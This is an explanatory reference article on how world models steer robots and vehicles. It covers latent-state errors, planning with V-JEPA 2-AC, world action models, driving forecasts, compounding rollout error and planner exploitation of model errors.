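# World models that drive robots and vehicles: how severe their failures are and how they are tested

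## World models, generative models and machines that move

A world model is a learned model that predicts how an environment will change, usually given an action. In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that people carry a "small-scale model" of reality and try out actions on it before they act. *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, a Stanford policy brief (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2026), traces the idea from Craik to the systems that Google DeepMind, Nvidia and some start-ups now build. Some of these systems only make pictures for people to look at, but others help steer robots and cars, where a wrong prediction can cause a collision, a crushed object or an injury.

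In *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a hypothetical case to show how a prediction error can lead to harm. A robot approaches an obstacle hidden behind something else. The robot's internal record of the scene has lost the obstacle's location, so its world model predicts a clear path. The planner, the procedure that compares predicted futures and picks an action, chooses that path. Nobody sees the prediction before the robot moves. The wheels follow their commands exactly, but the delay between command and motion may leave the robot too little time to stop.

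### What a world model computes

Yann LeCun, the Turing Award winner who now chairs the start-up AMI Labs, gave the definition in plain words in a lecture that Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports: take the current state of the world and an action you imagine taking, and predict the state that results. In symbols, write $s_t$ for the state of the world at time $t$ and $a_t$ for the action. A world model with learned parameters $\theta$ is then a probability distribution over the next state:

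$$p_\theta(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

It has to be a distribution because the same state and the same action can lead to different futures. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) has the example of a driver who slows down near an intersection in case another car runs the stop sign. Suppose the other car stops nineteen times in twenty. A model that gave only the likeliest future would predict a stop every time, and would omit the one case for which the driver slows down. (Some world models do give a single future. They are simpler to run, and they have this weakness.)

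The formula hides a difficulty, which is that no robot ever has $s_t$. The full state includes every object, position and speed, among them the things behind the pallet. A robot has only observations: camera frames, distance readings, the angles of its own joints. So the model compresses the history $h_t$ of observations and actions into a latent state, a set of numbers that stands in for the real situation, and predicts from that. In the notation of Wang and colleagues, slightly shortened, the two steps are

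$$z_t = e_\theta(h_t), \qquad p_\theta(z_{t+1}, r_t, c_t, o_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t)$$

where $e_\theta$ is the encoder that does the compressing and $z_t$ is the latent state. The other outputs are the reward $r$ (how well the task is going), a safety cost $c$ and the next observation $o$. The full version also has a marker for events such as the end of the task. Many models predict only some of these.

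In the hidden-obstacle case, the error is in $z_t$ before prediction begins, so even a perfect predictor starting from that latent state would show a clear path. Wang and colleagues add that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward and still differ in a variable that determines which action is safe. For example, a warehouse robot's latent state might contain everything needed to predict that a parcel will arrive on time, but not whether the shape beside the shelf is a carton or a crouching worker. Good task performance is therefore weak evidence that the latent state contains the information needed to act safely.

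One predicted step is rarely enough to choose an action, so the machine feeds each predicted state back into the model with the next action. The resulting chain of predictions is called a rollout. Errors can build up along the chain because each step after the first starts from the model's own output instead of a fresh observation.

A world model cannot move anything by itself. It predicts what would happen if a machine took a given action, and another component has to turn that prediction into an action. That component may be a planner, which compares possible futures, or a policy, a learned rule that maps observations directly to actions without such a comparison. *From World Models to World Action Models* (Zhang, Zeng and Zhang, 2026), a tutorial for roboticists, describes a newer hybrid called the world action model, a robot model that learns to predict future observations and actions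 together. Whichever component picks the action, an actuator (the motor, brake, steering unit or gripper) turns the command into motion.

A system runs in open loop when its outputs have no effect on its later inputs. An engineer who plays back a recorded drive and scores the model's forecast of each next second is working in open loop, because the recording continues in the same way however bad the forecasts are. In closed loop, each action changes what the system sees next. If a car drifts half a metre to the left, its next camera frame is taken from half a metre to the left, and the model bases its next prediction on that frame. Every machine in operation runs in closed loop, but much testing is done in open loop.

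### Predictive and generative are not opposites

*World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes one family of models as a shift from "generative" to "predictive" learning. The phrase has a precise meaning in that context, but the two categories overlap. "Generative" refers to the form of a model's output, such as text, images or video, while "predictive" means that the output describes what comes next. A model that takes a camera frame and a command for a robot arm and produces video of the following second is both. A model that draws a castle from a text prompt is only generative, because it doesn't forecast the consequences of an action.

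Video world models are both world models and generative models. They predict in what Zhang, Zeng and Zhang call observation space, so their output has the same form as their input, usually ordinary colour images.

Joint-embedding models predict representations instead of generating pixels. The best-known example is V-JEPA 2, which Assran, Bardes and colleagues built at Meta (*V-JEPA 2*, 2025). In the first stage of training, the researchers hide patches of a video clip. An encoder turns the visible part into a representation, and a predictor estimates the representation of the hidden patches. The training error is the absolute difference between this estimate and the representation that a second encoder computes from the complete clip. The encoder could eliminate the error by mapping every clip to the same numbers, but the representation would then be useless. To prevent this, the researchers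 make the second encoder a slowly updated average of the first and let no training signal flow back through it. In a later stage, they freeze the encoder and train a new predictor, with 300 million parameters, on less than 62 hours of robot video. The resulting model, V-JEPA 2-AC, takes an action as input and predicts the representation of the next frame. The team used it to plan movements of real robot arms.

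Trajectory forecasters, which are common in automated driving, predict only where the other cars, cyclists and pedestrians will go. Many do not take the vehicle's own action as an input, so by a strict definition they are borderline world models. It seems right to include them when a planner acts on their output. In Meta AI's account of LeCun's proposal, a world model predicts both how a scene evolves by itself and how it evolves under a proposed sequence of actions. Wang and colleagues include one-shot predictors in their survey once the outputs become the state of a continuing decision process.

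Some world models combine the generative and predictive approaches. Dreamer, a family of models from reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), trains its latent state partly by reconstructing the images it received, as a generative model would. Its rollouts then run entirely in the latent state, without generating images.

Behind the labels, researchers disagree about how much a model should try to predict. LeCun has argued for years against predicting everything, most recently in conversation with James Manyika (LeCun and Manyika (2026), in *Learning Abstractions*). Nobody can say exactly which word comes next in a sentence, but the vocabulary is finite, so a model can assign a probability to every word. With video, the set of possible next frames is so vast that, LeCun says, nobody knows how to represent a useful distribution over it, and much of what the next frame will contain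 is not in the input. He proposes learning a representation that discards whatever cannot be predicted, and making predictions within that representation. He compares this with the ideal gas law, which gives the pressure of a gas while ignoring the position and speed of every molecule. In the 2022 version of the argument, his example was a driver, who needs to anticipate the cars around her but does not need the position of each leaf on the trees by the road.

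The intractability of the full distribution over future frames does not rule out video models, because they can draw one plausible future, or fifty, without computing the probability of every possible frame. The objection that they waste effort is harder to dismiss, because a model trained on pixels uses capacity on details such as leaves, and generating frames is slow. Assran and colleagues suggest that the amount of computation needed to plan with generated video may explain why research on such models has so often reported visual quality instead of planning ability.

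But discarding detail can be dangerous. According to Meta AI's description, the encoder may drop information that is difficult to predict, which could include a child on the kerb as well as moving leaves. The training objective also rewards informative representations, which encourages the encoder to keep more detail, but neither incentive depends on whether that detail is relevant to safety. Whether the encoder keeps the information about the child is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between models and streets.

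Supporters of video models make two arguments. The first is that ordinary video is cheap to record and abundant online, while robot recordings with labelled actions are scarce, so a developer can learn most of the dynamics from video and use the scarce recordings only to connect pictures to commands. This is a good argument for learning from video but a weak one for generating it, because V-JEPA 2 also learned from more than a million hours of video and doesn't generate any.

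The second and better argument is that engineers can inspect a predicted video by watching it. In the simplest kind of world action model, one network generates a short video of the task going well and another works out the movements that would produce it. If the gripper in the video closes on empty air, anyone can see the mistake. Zhang and colleagues note in their tutorial that the system runs faster when developers skip the finished video and pass the network's internal features straight to the action module, but it becomes hard to tell whether the policy uses real information about the future or something that happens to correlate with the task. Models that predict the paths of a few tracked points on an object are in between in how easy they are to inspect, since a person can plot the paths.

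Even so, inspection helps mostly before deployment and after an accident. People can miss a physics error that looks natural on screen even when they have time to study it, and a person beside a moving robot doesn't have that time. Stanford Law School's *World Foundation Models and the Oversight of Physical AI* says that a machine can act on an error before anyone has had a chance to examine it.

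### What consumes the prediction

Wang and colleagues distinguish three ways of using a world model, and they are explicit that the architecture does not settle which one applies.

The most direct use is planning during operation. The robot or car carries the model on board, the planner proposes actions, and the model predicts the result of each. A wrong prediction can change the machine's next movement.

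A developer can instead train a policy on imagined experience. The model generates large numbers of rollouts, and the policy learns from them much as it would from real practice, but this costs far less and can't damage any equipment. The finished machine may contain only the policy, which makes the model's influence easy to overlook. If the model's predicted stopping distance for a loaded cart was too short, the policy has learned to brake late and will keep doing so even without the model.

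The remaining use of a world model is to evaluate another system. The model acts as a learned simulator that generates test situations or predicts how a candidate policy would perform, and a person or program uses the output to score the system. Because the model sends no commands to the machine, its errors cause harm indirectly, when a team releases a policy that did well in an inaccurate simulation. According to Wang and colleagues, the value of this evidence depends on how independent the evaluator is of the system under test and whether the simulated conditions cover those the machine will meet. One model can serve in several of these roles at once.

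A different and now widely quoted classification comes from Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist who co-founded World Labs. World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) starts from the textbook loop in which an agent acts, the action changes the state of the world, and the agent receives a new observation. Li then sorts models by which piece of that loop they put out:

- A *renderer* outputs observations, in practice pixels for human eyes. Visual quality is the measure of success. In Li's example, buildings that look flawless in a drone shot fall apart when someone tries to drive through the city below.
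- A *simulator* outputs state: geometry and physics accurate enough for an architect to measure, or for a robot to practise in.
- A *planner* outputs actions.

Li regards the simulator as the most consequential of these, though World Labs has a commercial interest in that view because it sells a product of roughly that kind. She also uses "planner" more broadly than usual, to include vision-language-action models. These are policies that turn images and instructions directly into robot movements and need not compare possible futures. Li says in the essay that the categories are merging. World Labs' model Marble outputs both a scene to look at and the collision surfaces that a physics engine needs, and several robotics groups have further trained video renderers to produce actions.

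Li's scheme sorts models by their output. For safety, it also matters how that output is used, because the same error can do different amounts of harm. A video model might sometimes show a cup resting safely when it is half over the edge of a table. A film-maker who uses the model gets an odd shot and deletes it. A robotics team that uses it as a test environment may pass a policy that drops cups. If a robot arm's planner chooses among the model's predictions, the error breaks a cup, or scalds someone if the cup holds a hot drink.

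Several people in law, policy and machine learning have reached much the same view. According to the Stanford Law School post, the risk depends on a component's role, its surroundings, its degree of autonomy and the safeguards around it. In the Stanford policy brief, Zhang and colleagues warn that developers can easily outgrow or game rules written for each category of model, and conclude that safeguards should depend on the context of deployment. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) groups methods by what their latent state is for rather than by how engineers build them.

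The same reasoning applies to language models. Anuradha Bhamidipaty, an engineer quoted in IBM's *Beyond language*, contrasts a language model that invents a reference in a summary, which is an inconvenience, with a model that invents the state of a piece of equipment and triggers a real intervention. She presents this as a difference between kinds of model, but it seems to depend on whether the output triggers an action. If a plant operator connected a language model's summary directly to a shut-off valve, with no one reading it first, an invented reading would also close the valve.

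A world model's architecture still affects which errors are likely and how engineers can find them. A video model that draws an obstacle a metre too far away produces a frame in which engineers can measure the error, but a latent-state model that loses the obstacle produces no image in which they might notice it is missing. Different designs therefore need different tests, even when the planner and the brakes are the same.

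## How a predicted future becomes a motor command

A motor needs a command, such as a distance to move or a torque to apply, but a world model supplies only predictions. Engineers turn predictions into commands in three main ways. A planner can test many actions in the model and pick the one with the best predicted result. A world action model can generate a future and the matching movements together. In automated driving, a model often forecasts what other road users will do, and a planner chooses the car's path based on that forecast. The choice of method matters for safety because it determines which prediction errors affect how the wheels or gripper move.

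### Planning by search: V-JEPA 2-AC

Assran and colleagues tested V-JEPA 2-AC on Franka robot arms in two laboratories. Each arm had a two-finger gripper and a single uncalibrated colour camera. Instead of a written instruction, the robot received a picture of the finished task. It then repeated these steps:

1. The encoder turns the current camera frame into a representation $z_k$ and the goal picture into a representation $z_g$.
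2. The planner draws 800 candidate actions at random. An action is seven numbers: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its orientation and one for how far it opens or closes.
3. The model predicts the representation that would follow each candidate.
4. The planner scores each candidate by the distance between that prediction and the goal.
5. The planner shifts its random draws towards the best-scoring candidates and draws again, for ten rounds in all.
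6. The arm carries out the resulting action, the camera takes a new frame, and the process starts again.

The score is called the energy, and lower is better:

$$\mathcal{E}(\hat a_{1:T};\, z_k, s_k, z_g) = \lVert P(\hat a_{1:T};\, s_k, z_k) - z_g \rVert_1$$

$P$ is the predictor, $s_k$ is the gripper's current position and orientation, $\hat a_{1:T}$ is a candidate sequence of $T$ actions, and the bars add up the absolute differences between the two representations. The search procedure, called the cross-entropy method, draws candidates from a bell curve that is initially centred on no movement. After each round it refits the curve to the best candidates, and the centre of the last curve becomes the chosen action. In the timed experiment, $T$ was 1, so the planner looked only one action ahead. Longer rollouts accumulate error and make the search much larger. Even with one action, choosing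 a movement took 8,000 predictions (800 candidates in each of ten rounds) and 16 seconds on one graphics card. A conventional controller then moved the joints.

This formula has no penalty for collisions. A hand between the gripper and the cup raises the energy only if it makes the predicted representation less like the goal picture. The team capped each movement at roughly 13 centimetres, but says it did so because large movements were unusual in the training data.

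The table shows how many of the ten trials succeeded for each task in each laboratory. The team further trained the comparison system, Octo, a policy that maps images directly to actions, on the same collection of robot recordings.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC, lab 1 | V-JEPA 2-AC, lab 2 | Octo, both labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 10/10 | 10/10 | 20/20 |
| Grasp a cup | 7/10 | 6/10 | 3/20 |
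| Grasp a box | 3/10 | 2/10 | 0/20 |
| Reach while holding a cup | 9/10 | 6/10 | 3/20 |
| Reach while holding a box | 8/10 | 7/10 | 14/20 |
| Pick up and place a cup | 8/10 | 8/10 | 3/20 |
| Pick up and place a box | 8/10 | 5/10 | 2/20 |

The advantage over Octo is clear for the cup and small or absent for reaching. The individual rates are much less certain. For example, 13 successes in 20 trials at placing a box are compatible with a true success rate of about 43% to 82%. The robot also placed the box more often than it grasped it, even though placing includes grasping. The two tasks used different goal pictures, which may explain the difference, but it is hard to tell from so few trials.

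For pick-and-place, people also gave the robot two pictures as intermediate goals, one of the object in the gripper and one of the object near its destination. The planner worked towards the first for four steps, the second for ten and the final goal for four. At 16 seconds each, those 18 steps take nearly five minutes to plan.

Planning with generated video was even slower. The same kind of search with Cosmos, Nvidia's video model, took four minutes per action with only 80 candidates per round. In the second laboratory, Cosmos reached the target position in 80% of trials, but it grasped the box in only 20% and failed every cup grasp and every pick-and-place trial. The comparison is not quite even because the Cosmos search used a tenth as many candidates, but using more would have made it slower.

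The team also plotted the energy for one reaching task across a range of possible movements. The correct movement was 10 centimetres along one axis, but the lowest energy was at about 5 centimetres. In open space, an error like this adds a step or two, because the robot takes a new picture and plans again. It would matter more at the rim of a cup, where the robot has to put one finger inside and one outside. The team reports that inaccurate actions made the gripper miss the rim.

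### World action models

A world action model avoids the search. It produces a future and the movements that go with it, usually by imitating recorded demonstrations. The simplest version, in which the video comes first and the movements follow from it, is called the cascaded design:

$$p(V, A \mid C) = p(V \mid C)\; p(A \mid C, V)$$

$C$ is the current camera view plus the instruction, $V$ is the future video and $A$ is a short sequence of actions, or "chunk". The last factor is an inverse dynamics model, which infers the movement that leads from the current scene to the scene a moment later. Zhang and colleagues warn in their tutorial that the action model can inherit the video model's mistakes.

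In the joint design, one model generates the video and the actions together. The action part can use the predicted video before it is fully generated, and training makes the video and actions consistent with each other. This training requires recordings with labelled actions, which are scarce, and the model has to predict both video and actions well.

Other designs use the future only as a lesson. *Fast-WAM* (2026) keeps video prediction during training and drops it when the robot runs. Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Forward Dynamics Models*, reverse the direction of the cascade, so that the model predicts the future from the action and never the action from the future:

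$$p(A, V \mid C) = p(A \mid C)\; p(V \mid C, A)$$

The robot then needs only the first factor, $p(A \mid C)$. It makes no predictions during operation, so prediction errors cannot occur at that stage, but the policy still retains what it learned from predictions in training.

A basic world action model outputs one chunk of actions without comparing alternatives, so a safety check has to come from another component. V-JEPA 2-AC, by contrast, scores thousands of candidate actions, so an engineer could in principle add a penalty for dangerous ones.

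Faster computation also leaves people less time to intervene. With 16 seconds between movements, a bystander has a chance to press the stop button, but *De-Diffusing WAMs* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cut the computing time of a cascaded model from 5,042 to 180 milliseconds per chunk. Chunks also create periods when the robot does not revise its plan. The model in *SelfWAM* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) predicts 32 actions and carries out 24 of them before it plans again from a new observation. If someone reaches into the workspace after the first action, the policy itself will not react until the remaining 23 are done.

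### How far the action depends on the imagined future

Errors in the predicted video are more dangerous the more closely the robot's actions follow it. When the actions hardly depend on the video, its errors matter less, but people watching it also learn less about what the robot will do. Two teams tested this dependence directly, and both used the way diffusion models generate video. The model starts from random noise and removes some of it at each of several steps, so different starting noise gives a different version of what happens next.

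Ma and colleagues added random noise once to the unfinished future partway through generation in a joint model, FastWAM-Joint, then let the model continue. They kept the camera image, the instruction and the unfinished actions the same, and compared the resulting actions with recorded ones. With the strongest noise, the action error rose by 5.52% on RoboTwin and 4.44% on LIBERO, two sets of simulated manipulation tasks. On recordings of five tasks with a real two-armed robot, it rose by 0.22% to 1.17%. Weak noise slightly reduced the error in two of the seven settings.

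This shows that the imagined future influences the action, since the team changed nothing else, but it is much weaker evidence about how dangerous prediction errors are. The model had several steps left to remove the added noise, and random noise is unlike the mistakes people worry about, such as a clear video in which an obstacle is missing. A small average increase could also hide a few large errors. The test ran in open loop, with no robot moving, so nobody could see whether a slightly worse action led to a dropped cup.

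The team's own design has zero sensitivity to this noise by construction, because it doesn't use the predicted future to generate actions. On the real robot, it succeeded in 83% of 100 trials, against 78% for FastWAM-Joint, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Zheng and colleagues tested whether different futures predicted from the same situation lead to different actions. They used LingBot-VA, a cascaded model, to generate 32 futures for each of 237 situations in RoboTwin, then passed every future to the same action model with its other inputs held fixed. Differences between futures from the same situation accounted for 6.6% of the variation in the video representations but only 0.030% of the variation in the actions.

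They also let the simulated robot act on the results, in 500 episodes per condition. It succeeded in 91.6% of episodes with fresh noise for every chunk, in 89.6% to 92.4% with one noise pattern reused throughout an episode, depending on the pattern, and in 92.0% with four futures averaged. They detected no systematic difference, but say this does not prove the conditions equivalent.

The 32 futures were too similar to show whether the action model ignores the video. The team looked for distinct alternatives among them, such as the arm going left in some videos and right in others, and found at most one situation in 237 with any sign of them. If every video shows the gripper approaching the same cup from the same side, swapping one for another should barely change the action, even if the action model follows the video. Swapping also cannot reveal an error that all 32 videos share. If the video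 model has lost track of an obstacle, every video will probably show a clear path.

Even this mild change sometimes affected the outcome. The team picked 30 scenes in which the futures seemed most likely to branch, and ran each eight times with different video noise. Successful runs stayed close together, typically within a centimetre over a movement of 43 centimetres. But in four scenes, the robot succeeded on some runs and failed on others.

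Tests on familiar tasks can also fail to show how much a model depends on the predicted future. In *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?*, Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2026) trained matched models that differed in whether the action part could read that future. On familiar LIBERO tasks, the models succeeded in 97.75% of trials when it could and 96.85% when it could not. When conditions such as lighting, camera angle and object layout changed, the rates fell to 67.72% and 53.75%.

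The video prediction did not have to be finished to guide the action. Zhou and colleagues ran the video part for a single step, when its input for the future was still pure noise, and then froze what it passed to the action part. Running nine more steps, which would have produced clear frames, added at most 1.8 percentage points in any of four tests. Apparently the network computes something useful about the future before it produces a clear picture, and the action depends more on that computation than on the picture. This weakens the argument that video models are safer because people can watch their predictions. In a model like this one, the clip may have had little effect on the movement, so a sensible clip is not good evidence of a sensible action.

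Researchers still disagree about whether a robot should generate futures while it works. *Fast-WAM* suggests that the main benefit may come from using them in training. *GlanceWAM* (2026) reports a 7.8% gain on simulated kitchen tasks from generating them during operation. It keeps the robot fast by predicting about three seconds ahead on a separate, slower update cycle. *Bind-WAM* (2026) offers a compromise: the model generates a future only when it is uncertain which object the instruction refers to.

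*What Matters in Designing World Action Models* (2026) fairly objects that comparing separately trained policies cannot establish that the generated future causes the difference between them. This objection applies to Zhou and colleagues' comparison of models with and without a generated future, but not to their finding about extra steps, which came from one trained model. The paper instead proposes corrupting the future inside a single model, or swapping the order of that future's two segments. Swapping seems the more informative test for safety, because each segment still looks plausible but the events are in the wrong order.

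### Driving: a path around other people's paths

For a car, much of the uncertainty lies in what other people will do. In a common design, the software detects the cars, cyclists and pedestrians nearby and forecasts several possible paths for each, with probabilities. A planner generates candidate trajectories for the car itself and scores each one against the forecasts. In simplified form:

$$J(\alpha) = \sum_k p_k\, C(\alpha, y_k)$$

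Here $\alpha$ is a candidate trajectory, $y_k$ is one possible future of the surrounding traffic, $p_k$ is its probability, and the cost $C$ rises with collisions, near misses, delay and hard braking. The planner picks the trajectory with the lowest total cost. A controller turns the first part of that trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands, and the cycle repeats a fraction of a second later. Waymo's deployed driverless taxis, for example, forecast the movements of nearby road users and take them into account when choosing a path.

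In this formula the futures $y_k$ do not depend on $\alpha$, so the planner treats other people as doing the same thing whatever the car does. It cannot predict that a cyclist will brake or swerve because the car has pulled out. A forecaster that takes the car's plan as an input can represent such reactions, but it has to learn them correctly.

Some models forecast occupied space instead of individual people. Wang and colleagues cite OccWorld, which predicts what parts of the three-dimensional space around the car will be occupied, giving the planner an explicit prediction of free space. According to their survey, models that represent objects or space may still miss rare objects, hidden objects and some possible futures.

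A world model can also affect driving without running in the car. comma.ai, which makes driver-assistance software, has trained a driving policy inside a learned simulator. The policy steers, the simulator generates what the camera would see next, and the policy learns from the consequences. Simulation helps because recordings of competent drivers contain few examples of a car drifting towards the kerb and recovering, while a simulator can produce as many as the developer wants. How useful these examples are depends on whether the simulated car responds to steering as a real one would.

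### From a wrong prediction to a harmful action

Wang and colleagues describe the path from error to harm as a chain. With their symbols spelled out, it runs:

$$\text{source } r \to \text{state } z_t \to \text{prediction } p_\theta \to \text{cost } \hat J_c \to \text{ranking of plans} \to \text{action } a_t \to \text{harm } H \to \text{later data } \mathcal{D}_{t+1}$$

Each arrow means that a change in one item causes a change in the next. Suppose dirt on a lens, the source $r$, hides a cyclist's outstretched arm. The latent state $z_t$ omits the arm signal, so the prediction $p_\theta$ assigns a low probability to a turn. The estimated safety cost $\hat J_c$ of overtaking falls, overtaking ranks first, and the action $a_t$ is to pull out. The resulting collision is $H$. The final term covers later observations, memory and training data. If the log wrongly records that the cyclist gave no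 signal, a model trained on it may repeat the mistake.

Real failures can bypass some of the steps between prediction and motor command. If an engineer sets the penalty for a near miss too low, a perfect forecast still leads to a bad ranking of possible actions. A basic world action model has no ranking step, so a corrupted prediction affects the action directly. A collision alone therefore does not show that the world model was at fault, which is why Wang and colleagues want investigators to identify the first thing that went wrong.

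Many prediction errors don't change the action. For the planner behind the cyclist, suppose that a collision while overtaking carries a penalty of 1,000 points and waiting carries a penalty of 20. If the cyclist turns out with probability $p$, and a turn during overtaking means a collision, overtaking has an expected penalty of $1000p$, so the planner overtakes whenever $p$ is below 2%. A model that predicts 60% when the true probability is 30% is badly wrong, but the car waits in either case. A model that predicts 1% when the true probability is 5% is off by only four percentage points, but the planner then calculates an expected penalty of 10 points instead of 50, so the car overtakes, with a 5% chance of hitting the cyclist.

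Wang and colleagues call an error of this kind decision-critical. It changes at least one relation that matters for safety, such as which plans are feasible, which of them is safest or which action the planner selects. Their test compares a reference model $M$ with an altered or updated model $M'$:

$$\mathrm{DCE}(M, M') = \mathbf{1}\left[\,G(M, z_t, \mathcal{A}_t) \neq G(M', z_t, \mathcal{A}_t)\,\right]$$

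$\mathcal{A}_t$ is the set of candidate plans, and $G$ lists the safety-relevant relations that a model implies for them. The result is 1 if the lists differ and 0 if they match. In the cyclist example, the result is 1 for the model that predicts 1%, and 0 for the model that predicts 60% if $G$ records only the chosen action.

The test is useful, but it needs a reference model that is right about the matter in question, which is easier to find in a simulator than on a road. Wang and colleagues also allow $G$ to include the smallest predicted safety margin. Almost any difference between two models would change this continuous number, so a tester would have to decide how large a change counts. The result also depends on the planner and the candidates. A result of 1 does not measure how bad the outcome would be, so Wang and colleagues want testers to report it with the relation that changed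 and what actually happened.

Zheng and colleagues measured a case in which a small part of a prediction had most of the effect on a robot's success. They trained one model to predict future video representations as accurately as possible, and another mainly to make predictions that led to accurate actions. With the same action model, the simulated robot succeeded in 78.2% of trials using the first model's predictions and 87.0% using the second's.

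The team then calculated, for each situation, a set of directions in which small changes to the predicted future would alter the action. They corrected the first model's prediction towards the second's along those directions only. The correction covered 1.4% of the squared difference between the two predictions, and the success rate rose to 87.3%. The other 98.6% of the difference made no detectable contribution to success. The failures were failed tasks in a simulator, and the experiment compared two models' predictions with each other, not with the truth. But a developer who judged the first model by its average prediction error would have had little reason to notice the small part of the difference that affected success.

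Average error can also miss a fault that directly affects which action the planner chooses. *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (2026) points out that training scores a prediction only for the recorded action, while a planner has to compare several actions from the same starting point. Because motion in a scene tends to continue, a model can achieve a low error by extending that motion and giving little weight to the action. In a car, such a model might predict nearly the same next second for braking as for coasting, which would leave the planner little basis for choosing to brake.

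## How prediction errors grow and mislead the planner

Errors build up along a rollout, so a prediction that is a centimetre off after one step may be much further off after ten. The planner can make this worse by choosing an action that looks best only because the model is wrong about it. Robot models learn mainly from recordings of successful attempts, so many predict success for movements that would fail.

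### Errors that build up along a rollout

Two numbers limit how fast the gap between prediction and reality can grow. The one-step error $e$ is the largest error the model makes in a single step when it starts from the real state. The sensitivity $L$ is the most that a single step can multiply an existing error, so if two starting states are 1 cm apart, the model's next predictions from them are at most $L$ cm apart.

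Let $x_h$ be the real state after $h$ steps, $\hat x_h$ the predicted one and $d_h$ the distance between them, with the same actions in both cases. In one step the real world turns $x_h$ into $f(x_h)$, and the model turns $\hat x_h$ into $\hat f(\hat x_h)$. Then

$$d_{h+1} \le \underbrace{\lVert \hat f(\hat x_h) - \hat f(x_h)\rVert}_{\text{old error, carried forward}} + \underbrace{\lVert \hat f(x_h) - f(x_h)\rVert}_{\text{new error}} \le L\,d_h + e$$

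If the rollout starts from the real state, $d_0 = 0$. The gap is then at most $e$ after one step, $e + Le$ after two and $e + Le + L^2e$ after three. After $H$ steps the sum is

$$d_H \le e\,(1 + L + \dots + L^{H-1}) = e\,\frac{L^H - 1}{L - 1}$$

At $L = 1$ the fraction is undefined, but the sum is just $H$ copies of $e$, so the bound is $He$. For a one-step error of 1 cm, the bound in centimetres is:

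| Sensitivity $L$ | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 3.4 | 4.5 | 4.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 1.2 | 1 | 7.4 | 26 | 187 |

The sensitivity depends largely on the physics. A ball in a bowl rolls to the same resting place from either side, so early errors fade and $L$ is below 1. A bottle tilted close to its tipping point either falls or rocks back, so a small error in the tilt soon becomes a large one. Contact is harder still, because a few millimetres can determine whether a gripper's finger slides into the cup or hits the rim, and $L$ must be large to cover both outcomes.

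The bound assumes the worst case, in which every error pushes in the same direction. If ten errors of about 1 cm had independent random signs, their typical total at $L = 1$ would be about 3 cm instead of 10. But model errors are often systematic. For example, a model that underestimates friction will predict that a box slides too far at every step. The sensitivity also has to hold at the predicted states, and a rollout that has drifted may reach states unlike any in the recordings, where nobody has measured the sensitivity.

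*LIBERO-VPro* (2026), a benchmark that mostly alters what a robot's cameras see, includes a test that suggests how much less often a robot succeeds when nothing corrects the drift. The test used LingBot-VA, the cascaded model from Zheng and colleagues' experiment with 32 futures. The model received a real camera observation at the start of each simulated task, and after that only its own predicted frames. Its success rate fell from 97.0% to 53.8% overall, and from 98% to 22% on the long tasks.

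We would expect the large drop on long tasks if prediction errors compound. But success also fell on the other three sets of tasks, to 81%, 60% and 52%, so length is probably not the only factor. The test also took away the robot's ability to notice accidents. Even an excellent forecast of a normal grasp will miss the occasional cup that slips, and without a camera the robot can't see the slip and try again. The figures therefore combine growing prediction error with the ordinary effect of working without a camera. The robot still finished more than half of the tasks, which is perhaps surprising, but it had trained on them, and a familiar movement can succeed without much feedback.

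A new observation replaces the predicted state with a measured one, so the next rollout starts with only the measurement error. If a robot observes after every step, prediction error builds up over one step instead of ten before the next measurement. But the planner still compares predictions over the whole horizon, and errors in the later steps can make it rank the wrong action first. A new frame also doesn't help with the hidden obstacle described at the beginning of this reference, because it doesn't appear in the camera image.

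Shorter horizons give errors less time to grow, but a planner must still look far enough ahead to respond to hazards. A car travelling at 15 metres per second that brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs 2.5 seconds and almost 19 metres to stop. A model that looked only one second ahead would first show a collision when the car was about 15 metres from the obstacle, which is too late to stop. Some systems keep the rollout short and add a learned estimate of how well things will go afterwards, and Wang and colleagues give TD-MPC as an example. Like the model's predictions, that estimate is learned and can be too favourable.

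### When the search selects the model's mistakes

Suppose a planner has 800 candidate actions that would all work equally well, and the model's score for each contains an independent error drawn from a bell curve centered on zero. The planner picks the action with the best score, which is the one with the most favorable error. Among 800 draws, that error is on average about 3.2 standard deviations from zero. If the standard deviation is 2 cm, the chosen action appears, on average, to end more than 6 cm closer to the goal than it really will.

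Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) approximates its size as $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the errors and $N$ is the number of candidates. The approximation is accurate only for very large $N$; for 800 candidates it gives 3.66 standard deviations instead of 3.2. It still shows that doubling $\sigma$ doubles the false advantage, while adding candidates increases it slowly. The actual advantage is about 1.5 standard deviations for 10 candidates and 2.5 for 100. An error that all candidates share has no effect on the choice.

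So far there is no harm, because the 800 actions are equally good. Problems start when the model predicts the results of some actions less accurately than others. Suppose ten familiar actions each have a real cost of 10 and a scoring error of 1, while 790 unfamiliar actions each have a real cost of 15 and a scoring error of 3. On average, the best-looking familiar action will appear to cost about 8.5, and the best-looking unfamiliar action about 5.5. The planner will therefore usually choose an unfamiliar action, at a real cost of 15.

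Planner exploitation occurs when the planner selects an action because a model error makes it look better than it is. The planner does this simply by picking the action with the lowest score. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) points out that the problem does not depend on a particular search method. It can occur whenever the search concentrates on model errors that are rare in the training data.

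Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured the effect with a test that is easy to repeat. They let a planner search as usual, but executed its current plan in a simulator after every round. In one task, Wall, a simulated agent must get through a door between two rooms. The planner used the cross-entropy method with DINO-WM, a latent world model used to plan towards a goal image. Over 148 problems, success peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. The predicted cost, which the planner minimises, kept falling throughout, even as the plans got worse in the simulator.

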